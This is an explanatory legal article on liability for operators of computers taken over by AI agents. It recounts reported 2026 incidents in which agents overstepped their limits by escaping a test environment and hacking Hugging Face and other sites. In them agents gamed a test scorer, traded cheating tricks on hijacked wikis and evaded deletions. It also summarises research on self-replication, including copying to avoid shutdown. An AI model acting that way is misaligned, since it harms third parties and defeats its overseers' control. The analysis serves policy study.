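# Liability for operators of computers that an AI system takes over

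## What it means for an AI system to take over a computer

Operator liability for AI takeovers is a proposed rule of civil law. If an AI system got onto a computer without permission and used it to harm other people, whoever administers the computer would pay for the harm. Supporters expect the rule to compensate victims and give operators a reason to secure their machines. No court appears to have decided such a case and no statute appears to address it directly, so the subject consists partly of law made for other purposes and partly of argument about what the law should be.

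"AI system" here mostly means an agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, open web pages and write files over many steps with little or no human approval. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. It runs on compute (processors, memory and storage) that somebody administers.

### The parties and the two kinds of liability

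Suppose an accounting firm rents a server from a cloud company to run its client portal. An AI agent gets onto the server and uses it to break into a hospital's records. The accounting firm is the operator, because it administers the machine and can decide how to secure it. It is also a tenant, the customer of a cloud provider that owns or leases the hardware. If the firm kept the server in its own office, it would still be the operator, but there would be no cloud provider. The hospital is the downstream victim, a third party with no prior relation to the firm. The developer trained the agent's model, and the deployer chose to run the agent and set it to work. One company can be both. The takeover is the agent's use of the firm's server without the firm's consent. The server becomes a hijacked host once the agent uses it against the hospital.

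The agent cannot pay for any of this because it is not a legal person and owns nothing a court could seize. The hospital therefore has to find a human being or a company to sue.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. To recover from the accounting firm, the hospital would have to show all four of the following: that the firm owed it a duty to take reasonable care, that the firm failed to take that care, that the failure caused the loss, and that courts award damages for that kind of loss. Courts judge care by what a sensible operator in the same position would have done, so a firm that kept its server up to date and still lost it to a flaw nobody knew about would ordinarily owe nothing. Duty is hard to prove here because the firm and the hospital are strangers, and causation is hard to prove because something other than the firm carried out the break-in. Lawyers call conduct that comes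 between a defendant's failure and the harm an intervening act, and it may relieve the defendant of liability.

Under strict liability, a firm whose server was hijacked would owe the hospital the same damages whether or not its security was good. The hospital would still have to prove that the harm came from the firm's server and how much it cost. Common-law courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, and many countries apply a version of it to the makers of defective products.

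### Five ways an agent can misuse a computer

An agent's model usually runs in a data centre, and a different computer carries out its commands. A controlling program sends the model text, the model sends back a command, and the other computer, which can be quite ordinary, runs it. This makes five situations possible, and they differ in what the operator of the affected computer could have done about them.

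1. The agent uses a breached machine as a relay or a store. Its traffic passes through the machine, or its files wait there, and nothing resembling AI runs on it.
2. The agent runs commands on the breached machine while the model runs elsewhere.
3. The agent copies the model's weights onto the breached machine and runs the model there.
4. The agent rents compute under a false identity. It breaks into nothing: a cloud provider accepts a customer who does not exist.
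5. The agent exceeds its limits on machines that belong to its own developer.

An AI agent takes over a stranger's computer when it relays traffic through the machine, runs commands on it or runs a copy of the model on it. The case is harder when the agent rents a computer by lying to the provider, because the provider did consent. There is also no careless tenant to sue, since the agent itself is the tenant, so any complaint would concern how the provider checks its customers' identities. When an agent exceeds its permissions on its developer's own machines, the operator and the developer are the same company, and a victim who can already sue the developer gains little from a separate rule about operators.

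The operator matters most when the hijacked computer runs a full copy of the model. If the model runs elsewhere, whoever runs it can stop the agent everywhere at once by switching the model off, but a copy on a hijacked computer keeps working until someone with control of that computer shuts it down.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its models in a research environment that it meant to keep off the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the intrusion took place on 11–13 July, and agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face operated the breached machines. The agents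 ran commands on them, but the models ran elsewhere, as part of evaluations in OpenAI's research environment. The intrusion harmed Hugging Face and some users who kept private data with it. Those users already had a relationship with the company, so they are not downstream victims.

OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, and nobody there intended the attack. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to find out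 how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

These figures are reliable on the overall scale of the event but less reliable on its limits. METR looked almost only at the week of the attack, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators had so much material that they had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) cites Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who held that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible.

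The closest thing in the affair to a hijacked host was a container, a walled-off portion of a machine, that belonged to a third party, a customer of the cloud provider Modal. The customer was running an application there that anyone on the internet could reach without logging in. One of the agents took full control inside the container, and OpenAI writes that the agent used it as a relay and as a launchpad for its work inside Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had published the open endpoint and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI agrees that the platform was not compromised, but adds that the agent still had to exploit the application to gain control.

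The parties match the accounting firm and the hospital almost one for one. Modal is the cloud provider, its customer is the tenant and operator, and Hugging Face is the downstream victim, at least if it had no earlier dealings with the customer. It is unclear how much the open endpoint harmed Hugging Face, because a better-secured container might not have kept the file private. On 12 July, an agent working from the customer's container downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a Hugging Face user's account. That same evening, according to OpenAI, an agent fetched the same file through a service inside OpenAI's own research environment.

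From 9 to 13 July, agents also stored credentials, attack files and responses in one user's account on a service that OpenAI names only as Organization 1, using a login that was already public. OpenAI found no sign of damage to the service beyond the use of that account. This is a minimal case of the relay-or-store situation, since the account holder administered little more than a password and the service ran the machines.

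Some of the agents' activity stayed within OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over a cluster in OpenAI's cloud environment and created public entry points that may have exposed part of its research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face attack, and it did not involve anyone else's computers. The internal history is still relevant to who should be responsible for the agents' other activity. An alert on 27 June had led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using an internal service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

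A milder and slower episode had started in May, on a wiki for German-speaking programmers called DseWiki. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, report that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site, where the agents had been trading ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. OpenAI said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. It later acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

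Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, supplies the wiki's hosting space and software, and someone else operates the site. Much of the traffic in the server logs came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This suggests that the agents were working from Azure, but it does not prove that the model ran there. The known harm is the operator's lost time. Leitner told Satter and Seetharaman that cleaning up took hours (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). Neither Reuters account names a third party that the agents harmed from the wiki.

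It is debatable whether this was a takeover. Anyone can edit a wiki, and Satter and Seetharaman judge that the behaviour fell short of hacking and in some ways resembled spam. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told them that efforts to tamper with the site itself were attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputes. Consent is easier to assess from June onward, when a moderator began deleting the pages and agents set up backup pages to get round the deletions. By then, the agents plainly no longer had whatever permission an open wiki gives.

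Investigators disagree on the number of other affected sites, with one counting 18 and another 23. Satter and Seetharaman report that these sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers, and link-shortening services at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Most of these operators probably have no security team.

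After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. It found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained the company's credentials and used them to reach more of its infrastructure.

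The security company operated the scanner and bore the harm that Anthropic describes. Anthropic mentions no attack from the scanner on anyone outside the company, and it does not identify the operators of the other 14 systems. The agent's code ran on the scanner while the model ran elsewhere, as at Hugging Face. Anthropic does not say whose hardware the model ran on, but it says that such tests use dedicated infrastructure separate from its sensitive internal systems and that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents. The prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had left the connection open.

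In one of the other two incidents, an older model, Opus 4.7, reached a company's database and several hundred rows of its production data. In the other, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic attributes the compromises to basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. That matters for negligence because a sensible operator fixes weak passwords. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything, which also matters because operators cannot end a takeover they are unaware of.

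OpenAI disclosed more cases in October 2026. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that models OpenAI had asked to look up public data instead entered live systems and took non-public records, and that another model spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to finish a coding task. By then OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report by Financiarul. The four newest entries were incidents from June, three of which OpenAI discovered only in August or September.

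### Tests of self-replication

None of these accounts describes a model running on a machine it had broken into, and they leave open whether that has ever happened outside a test. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that it can be done, and their results give some idea of which operators it could affect.

Earlier tests did not require the AI system to break into a computer. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 AI systems access to a second device, simulated on a physical server at Fudan University in Shanghai, and told each to make a separate working copy of itself there. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) to 70 per cent for one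 with 123 billion. A model of the smaller size can run on a personal computer. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black and colleagues, divided the job into parts such as obtaining resources and setting up on new compute. Given ten tries at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but it never had to put the parts together.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) combined hacking with self-replication, and the researchers say that to their knowledge they were the first to do so. Their agent had to break into a target machine, move a model's weights and the controlling software onto it, and start a copy that answered requests. Each target ran a web application with a single known type of weakness and no other defences. Models with publicly downloadable weights copied themselves. Claude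 and GPT models could not, because their weights stay with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the researchers had them install a copy of the openly available Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Hardware running the model | Working copies, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | two H100 processors | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100 processor | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | one A100 processor | 4 of 31 (13%) |
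| Qwen3.5-35B | one A100 processor | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | the developer's servers | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | the developer's servers | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Some of these rates fall sharply if refusals count as failures. Qwen3.5-122B declined the task in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its rate from 19 to about 7 per cent. Success rates have risen across model generations, from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the same test. Anthropic has built stronger models since, so the highest rate may already be out of date.

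Copies could also make further copies. In the controlled setting, the success rate for Qwen3.5-122B was 9 per cent on the second jump and 6 per cent on the third. Air and colleagues then rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single instruction. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

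These tests measured what agents could do when researchers asked them to, against targets chosen to be easy. Whether an agent would try this unprompted is a separate question. Pan and colleagues do report runs in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that it would be shut down and copied itself without being told to, in a scenario they had built to test whether it would.

The hardware these models need considerably limits which operators could end up hosting one. Every target in the four-country run had an A100 or H100, a data-centre processor, with 80 gigabytes of memory. A typical small-business web server has nothing comparable. An agent could relay traffic through such a server or run commands on it, but would struggle to run one of these models there at a useful speed. For now, the operators who could find a capable model running on their equipment are mostly those who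 own or rent AI hardware, while almost anyone with a machine on the internet could find an agent using it in other ways. If smaller models become more capable, more operators could find one running on their equipment.

### Why a victim might turn to the operator

The developer is the obvious defendant in most of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic trained and ran the models, gave them hacking tests in several of the cases, and later admitted their role. A victim has reason to look for another defendant only when there is no such developer.

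The AI system that took over a computer may be unknown. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but when it announced the breach on 16 July, it wrote that the model was "still not known", as quoted in Scientific American. OpenAI came forward five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. After an alert on its own systems, it had found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face knew to be stolen. A developer that keeps worse records or prefers to stay quiet might never be found. On the German wiki, outside researchers had to trace the activity from usernames and server logs, and it had begun about four months before OpenAI acknowledged it.

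A victim may also be unable to collect damages from a developer whose identity is known. If the developer is abroad, the victim can collect only what the courts of its home country will enforce. If the developer is insolvent, or the loss is far larger than its assets, it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it owes.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer can't tell who is running it or shut it down. The victim's natural target is then the deployer, who may be an anonymous individual with no money. If the model has copied itself from host to host, as in the test by Air and colleagues, it may also be impossible to trace it back to a deployer. An untethered agent is one whose acts cannot usefully be traced to any person or company that can be held to account. The operator of a hijacked host looks most attractive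 as a defendant when the agent is untethered, because the operator has a named account with a cloud provider or an internet company, and possibly insurance.

Leitner, who was affected by one of these incidents, places responsibility with "the people and organizations behind" the AI. Several of the operators were also victims, and suing some of them would recover little even if the law made them liable. A court could easily identify the operator of a largely dormant programming wiki, for example, but that operator would probably own far less than a hospital might lose.

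## Which operators would pay, and for what

A law making operators liable when an AI system takes over their computers could take at least four forms. They differ in who pays and for which part of the harm, and under some of them a victim would often have nobody to sue. Some resemble existing statutes on notices and customer identification.

| Rule | Trigger | Who pays | Damages | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
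| Weak-security rule | Poor security let an AI system take over the computer, and the system harmed someone from it | The operator whose security was poor | All harm from the computer that reasonable security would have prevented | The security was reasonable, or the system would have got in anyway |
| Any-harm rule | An AI system took over the computer and harmed someone from it | The operator, however careful it was | All harm from the computer | The harm came from somewhere else |
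| Notice rule | The operator knew of the misuse, or someone told it, and it did not stop the misuse within a reasonable time | The operator that had notice | Only the harm after that time | Nobody gave notice, the notice was too vague to act on, or the operator could not have stopped the misuse |
| Unregistered-agent rule | A business knowingly served an AI agent that had no valid registration, and the agent harmed someone | The business that served it | All harm the agent did by means of the service | The agent showed valid-looking credentials, or the business did not know its customer was an AI |

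The weak-security rule applies ordinary negligence to one kind of accident. The victim has to show that the bad security allowed the break-in. If an operator kept a guessable password but the agent came in through a flaw nobody knew about, the operator would owe nothing. The any-harm rule is strict liability, so the victim wouldn't have to prove that the operator's security was bad.

Under the notice rule, an operator owes nothing for harm done before it received notice, even if its security was terrible. Courts would have to decide what counts as notice, which could be difficult. For example, the alert that OpenAI's staff received two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face might count as notice of the later harm, or only as a sign that something was odd.

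Of the four rules, only the unregistered-agent rule applies to defendants who chose to do business with the agent. It requires a public register of AI agents so that sellers can check a customer's credentials, but no such register exists yet.

### The hospital's claim under each rule

Suppose the accounting firm's server is a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that software makes behave like a separate computer. The cloud provider owns the physical computer and keeps it in a building owned by a third company, which supplies space, electricity and cooling. An AI agent gets into the server through a flaw in the firm's client portal. The maker of the portal software released a fix two months earlier, but the firm never installed it.

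The agent breaks into the hospital's systems from the virtual machine, and by noon on Thursday the attack has cost the hospital $2 million. The hospital's staff then find the internet address behind the attack, which belongs to the cloud provider. They write to the provider, which forwards the message to the firm within the hour. Neither company acts on it until Saturday, and by then the hospital has lost another $1 million.

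Under the weak-security rule, the firm owes the whole $3 million if a court finds that two months is too long to leave a fix uninstalled. The cloud provider owes nothing, because maintaining the portal was the firm's job. The provider could be liable if the agent had come in through its own systems, for example by breaking into the website where tenants manage their machines. The building company owes nothing either way, because its locks and cameras can't stop an intruder that arrives over the internet.

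Under the any-harm rule, someone owes $3 million whether or not the firm had installed the fix, so the dispute is over who counts as the operator. The firm administers the virtual machine, and the provider administers the physical computer it runs on. The agent took over only the virtual machine, so the firm pays. If the statute named the owner of the hardware instead, the provider would pay. Lawmakers might well prefer that, since a small accounting firm may not have $3 million. A carelessly drafted law that made "whoever runs the data centre" liable might even apply to the building company, which cannot log in to any of the computers.

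The firm and the provider both knew about the attack by early Thursday afternoon, and either could have shut down the virtual machine in minutes. Under the notice rule, they owe the hospital $1 million between them, less whatever it lost in the time a reasonable company would have needed to react. The hospital bears the first $2 million of its losses. If the hospital had also written to the building company, that company could have stopped the attack only by cutting the electricity to computers that many other customers were using. A sensible notice rule would therefore cover only those who can stop the agent without seriously harming bystanders.

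Under the unregistered-agent rule, nobody pays. The provider rented the machine to an accounting firm with real people behind it, and the firm had no dealings with the agent, which broke in.

The outcome changes if the agent rents the virtual machine itself by posing as a small company. There is no tenant to blame and no break-in, so the hospital recovers nothing under the weak-security rule. Under the unregistered-agent rule, the provider owes $3 million if it knew that its customer was an unregistered agent, and nothing if it was deceived. It still owes up to $1 million under the notice rule. The any-harm rule may or may not apply, because the provider agreed to rent the machine but did not agree to rent it to this agent. The statute would have to specify whether that counts as a takeover.

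### Which precautions each rule rewards

Only the weak-security and any-harm rules give an operator a direct financial reason to secure a server before anything goes wrong.

Under the weak-security rule, an operator that meets the standard doesn't pay, so it has good reason to install fixes, replace weak passwords and put a login on anything that faces the internet, but little reason to do more. The Modal customer whose application anyone could reach without logging in would be the clearest target among the operators in the 2026 incidents. The security company whose scanner ran Claude's malicious package is a harder case. The scanner installs unfamiliar packages on purpose, so a court would have to ask how well the company had isolated the scanner from everything else.

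The any-harm rule also gives operators a reason to take precautions that a court might never have demanded, such as limiting which outside addresses a server can contact or switching off a machine they no longer use. But if the defendant is the cloud provider, a rule meant to improve security would mostly lead to closer monitoring of customers. The provider can't install the accounting firm's fixes because it doesn't administer the firm's virtual machine, but it can watch its tenants' machines, check who the tenants are and turn away the ones that look risky.

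The notice rule usefully rewards a quick response to complaints, but that response may come too late. The model in the four-country test by Air and colleagues finished spreading within three hours. Under this rule, the two organisations that Anthropic contacted would have owed strangers nothing for the period before Anthropic called, because they had not noticed anything.

Holding operators liable only for what they know also discourages them from looking for intruders. An operator that searches its server may find one and become exposed to liability, while an operator that never looks is safe until somebody notifies it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) raise a similar worry about negligence claims against AI developers, who might avoid investigating or documenting a risk in case the record later helps a plaintiff. One remedy would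 be to hold operators liable for what they should have known as well as what they did know. This would create a duty to monitor, which a cloud provider could meet far more easily than the Massachusetts schoolteacher with a chemistry wiki.

Knowledge is also weak evidence that an operator is to blame if the operator is already trying to stop the AI system, as the moderator of the German programmers' wiki was. A fair rule based on notice would have to excuse an operator that takes reasonable steps and fails.

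The unregistered-agent rule gives sellers a reason to check their customers but not to improve their security. If a seller has to pay only when it *knows* its customer is an unregistered agent, even the reason to check is lost, because the seller can avoid liability by not asking.

### Deployer liability and the surveillance objection

Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for making operators of hijacked computers liable, although writing on AI agents is scattered enough that one may have gone unnoticed. The survey of US tort law by van der Merwe and colleagues focuses on the companies that develop the most capable models. It says that tort law might also be useful for governing cloud compute providers, among others, but leaves them to future work. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four parties who might share responsibility for an agent's acts: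 the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. It does not list a tenant whose machine the agent broke into.

The closest proposals concern defendants other than the operators of computers that an AI takes over. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a July 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes making anyone who deploys an AI model civilly and criminally liable for its acts, regardless of fault, as though the deployer had committed them. Where liability depends on intent, a court would consider whether the AI had that intent.

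In the post's examples, whoever runs the model is responsible, even if someone else owns the hardware. If Anthropic runs Claude on Google's hardware, Anthropic is responsible. If Google runs Kimi, another company's model, on its own hardware, Google is responsible. A private individual who runs DeepSeek is responsible whether the model is on a home computer or in the cloud. The reasoning is that regulation works best when it puts full responsibility on the single party most able to prevent the harm.

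The post's author said in a reply that the deployer was responsible and the hardware owner was not. The reply was to a commenter who had misread the examples as making companies liable for whatever runs on their hardware. The commenter argued that if a customer rents hardware from Google to run a model, the customer should be liable, because making Google liable would require companies to monitor their users to a degree that the law ought to discourage. The commenter accepted the correction.

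The author therefore never had to defend hardware-owner liability and did not answer the objection to it. Another commenter wanted courts to be able to ban a model that had broken the law, and suggested requiring large-scale providers of AI hardware to scan their servers for banned models. A critic compared such bans to past government attempts to restrict encryption software.

The surveillance objection is strong against a rule aimed at cloud providers and much weaker against one aimed at tenants. To check whether an agent has taken over the accounting firm's virtual machine, the provider might have to inspect other people's tax records. The firm can inspect the same machine without learning anything it isn't already entitled to know. A provider could monitor only outward signs, such as a machine suddenly contacting thousands of unfamiliar addresses, but an agent whose traffic looks ordinary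 would escape detection. With millions of dollars at stake, the provider would therefore have a reason to inspect the machine's contents.

The objection is weaker against a notice rule, because the provider only has to examine the machine that somebody complained about. But a notice rule may lead a provider to switch off a machine after any complaint, even a false one, because leaving it on risks liability while switching it off loses only one small customer.

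The LessWrong rule works well for most of the 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI or Anthropic was plainly the deployer, but it has a gap where nobody deployed the AI. Suppose an earlier copy of the agent installed the one on the accounting firm's machine. The firm never chose to run the model, so it is hard to call the firm a deployer. If investigators can trace the copies back to whoever started the first one, the rule presumably makes that person liable for the later copies. If they can't, the hospital has no one to sue under the rule.

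Finding the deployer may not help much either. A commenter pointed out that any individual who wanted to deploy an AI under this rule would first set up a limited company solely to take on the liability. The hospital could win a lawsuit against such a company and collect nothing.

The post's reasoning could still support holding the operator liable in some of these cases. Once the deployer is excluded, the firm that left a fix uninstalled for two months may well be the party that was most able to prevent the harm. The post does not draw that conclusion, and its principle would not justify applying the any-harm rule to a firm that had done everything it reasonably could.

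A hypothetical in the comments shows how an AI might exploit the gaps between these rules. A model learns that its developer will not be allowed to release it, so it publishes itself on a file-sharing network. It then hacks the enemies of whoever is running it, but only when it predicts that this person will escape liability. People who have heard the rumours run it and avoid learning more. A sceptical reply was that anyone who did this would already be negligent. That is probably right under a negligence standard, but a notice rule that requires actual knowledge would protect people who avoid learning more.

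### Liability for dealing with unregistered agents

Pearson's August 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* starts with the cases that deployer liability misses. Pearson writes that an agent can become untethered because its creator died or disappeared, because its creator is in a country that ordinary law cannot reach, such as North Korea, or because a long chain of agents created one another. Some people untether agents deliberately. Pearson reports that platforms already offer agents that have no activity logs or off switch and can duplicate themselves if someone tries to stop them.

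Pearson asks whether such agents would behave better if the law allowed or required them to own assets that a court could take away. The essay explores the idea but does not recommend it. The scheme works only if courts can tell which agent did what, so each agent would register and present a credential when it acts. Pearson considers compute the clearest place to start requiring credentials, because no AI system can operate without it.

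The unregistered-agent rule is meant to enforce registration. Pearson suggests that people, companies and registered agents could be liable for dealing with an unregistered agent in any capacity, perhaps even for what the agent itself does. Taken literally, this is much harsher than the version in the table above. A provider that rented an unregistered agent one machine for an hour could owe damages for something the agent did a month later from somewhere else. The rule is deliberately severe so that almost everyone will refuse to deal with such agents.

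The essay borrows an analogy from Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality. Maritime law presumes that such a ship is acting unlawfully, and Rajagopalan would let every compliant provider refuse the agent on the same basis. Maritime law also lets a victim have a ship seized and sold when its owner is unknown or bankrupt. That part of the comparison fails for a hijacked computer, because the computer is the only physical thing to seize and it belongs to an operator that did not send the agent out.

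Pearson acknowledges that checking credentials at the point of sale does not catch an agent running an openly available model on its own hardware. The checks work best while a few large firms own most of the compute on the market, and small or foreign providers may not comply. An agent could also use stolen credentials or pay a person to open an account for it. Pearson concedes that the scheme mainly catches agents that were already fairly law-abiding.

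*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, develops a similar idea in more legal detail. It proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would carry a digital signature that anyone could check against a public register, so a victim could trace a signed act to the A-corp and from there to its owners. The paper favours limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than its stake, with the usual exceptions for fraud and for companies that hold too little money.

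Under this proposal, the law can influence an AI through its need for compute, because an agent whose A-corp loses its money can no longer buy compute and so cannot run. Arbel and colleagues extend the argument to a model that secretly copies its weights out of its developer's control. They write that weights in a folder do nothing by themselves, like DNA in a test tube. The copy has to run somewhere, and a seller of compute would rather deal with an A-corp because a contract with one gives the seller legal protection.

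Arbel and colleagues do not expect sellers to check credentials voluntarily. Some counterparties want anonymity, and others would rather not know, because someone who never checks "cannot be blamed for what they did not know." They would therefore require businesses and platforms to verify the credentials of any AI agent they deal with. They suggest that penalties for failing to do so might include joint liability, which would let a victim claim from the business as well as from whoever is behind the agent. Unlike a rule that covers only knowing dealings, this would reach businesses that avoid finding out, but it would make every seller investigate its customers. A milder version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

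An A-corp must have human owners, so an AI agent without an owner could not lawfully have an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the people behind an agent may be dead, abroad, unable to pay or hard to find. If an ownerless agent already has an A-corp, the victim can at least claim against the company's assets. If it never had an A-corp, the plan relies on businesses refusing to serve it.

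Both proposals therefore have the same weakness against takeovers. They control the sale of compute, and an agent that breaks into a computer, as the models did in the test by Air and colleagues, isn't buying any. Strict registration could even make things worse for operators, because the harder it is for an unregistered agent to rent a machine, the more it gains by stealing one. A government that adopted the unregistered-agent rule would have more reason to worry about badly secured servers, and the rule would do nothing to secure them.

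Arbel and colleagues make an argument relevant to hijacked operators. Their article opens with a story about a homeowner who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant brings in other agents, and the home network ends up connecting through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, after some AI uses default passwords to get in. The homeowner learns of this three months later from the FBI. Unlike the accounting firm, the homeowner authorised an AI to do something. Even so, Arbel and colleagues argue that making people pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing and may seem unfair. The same reasoning counts against the any-harm rule for a firm whose server was up to date, but not against the weak-security rule for a firm that ignored a fix for two months.

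### Developer liability for stolen or published weights

The main rival to these approaches holds the developer responsible even after the model has left its control. Arnold (2023) argued for this on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. In the text published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold asks Congress to consider strict liability for developers when someone maliciously uses a system taken from them or weights they have published, or to create a legal duty instead. The stated aim is to place responsibility on those best able to protect and compensate victims.

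The phrase "malicious use" fits theft of a model better than a case where the model copied itself out, because then there may be no user at all. A separate recommendation in the statement would make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure, which might cover the hospital's claim whether the model was stolen or copied itself out.

The model bill summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (July 2026) would make the developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that the model causes. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, the victim could claim the full amount from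 any of them, and they would then divide it according to how much each had contributed. The economist Robin Hanson and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* also favour strict liability, on broader grounds.

Suing the developer has clear advantages over suing an accounting firm. A large developer can pay far more, and only the developer can secure the weights before a theft or decide not to publish them. Deployer liability might even encourage developers to release weights. Critics of the LessWrong post warned that a company facing unlimited liability for the models it runs would look for ways to hand over the weights and let other people run them. The post's author thought the effect might be the reverse, because a business that could pay Anthropic to bear the risk of running Claude would have less reason to run an open model itself. If developers stayed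 liable after release, they could not avoid liability by publishing the weights.

The hospital might still collect nothing. It would first have to show whose model attacked it, which even Hugging Face could not do on its own in July. A $3 million loss at one hospital may also fall well short of what the Future of Life Institute's bill would count as catastrophic. For a model released in October 2026, the bill's five-year period would end in October 2031, but anyone who had kept a copy of the published weights could still run the model after that.

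The developer may also be in another country. In the test by Air and colleagues, the models that copied their own weights onto hacked machines were all versions of Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. A hospital outside China would therefore have to enforce any judgment against Alibaba abroad.

Existing law isn't much of a substitute. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, US courts are generally reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities, and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its possession. They consider a duty to secure the weights of high-risk models plausible, but under that duty a developer would be liable for a theft only if it had been careless.

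Developer liability also does not change the accounting firm's behaviour. Alibaba or OpenAI cannot install a fix on the firm's portal, and if the developer always pays, the firm has no more reason to install it than it has today. The weak-security rule addresses a different precaution, so a legislature could adopt both. That would still leave the hardest case for the hospital, in which nobody can trace the agent and it ran on the server of a firm that had installed every fix. Of the rules described here, only the any-harm rule would then make anyone pay for the first $2 million. The firm would pay, even though it had done nothing wrong.

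## Whether an operator owes strangers a secure server

The weak-security rule would make the accounting firm pay for carelessness, much as ordinary negligence law does. But the hospital would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care before a court considered the firm's two-month delay in fixing its portal. In American courts the judge decides whether a duty exists, so a firm that owed none can have the case dismissed before a jury hears about its security. Courts in other countries may set the limits of the duty differently.

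### Duties to strangers

By default, American law doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's wrongdoing. The main exception covers people who created the danger themselves. The American Law Institute summarizes the case law in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which courts are free to follow or reject. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. Under section 37, anyone whose conduct has not created a risk of physical or emotional harm owes no duty of care unless a special duty applies, such as one based on a statute or on a relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer.

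It is unclear which section covers an insecure server. Heverly points out in *More Is Different* (2020) that a court could describe the same facts in two ways. It could say the firm created a risk by connecting a badly secured machine to the internet, and so had a duty of care. Or it could say the firm merely failed to protect strangers from hackers, in which case the firm probably had no duty, because it has no relationship with the attacker or the hospital and none of the special duties clearly fits.

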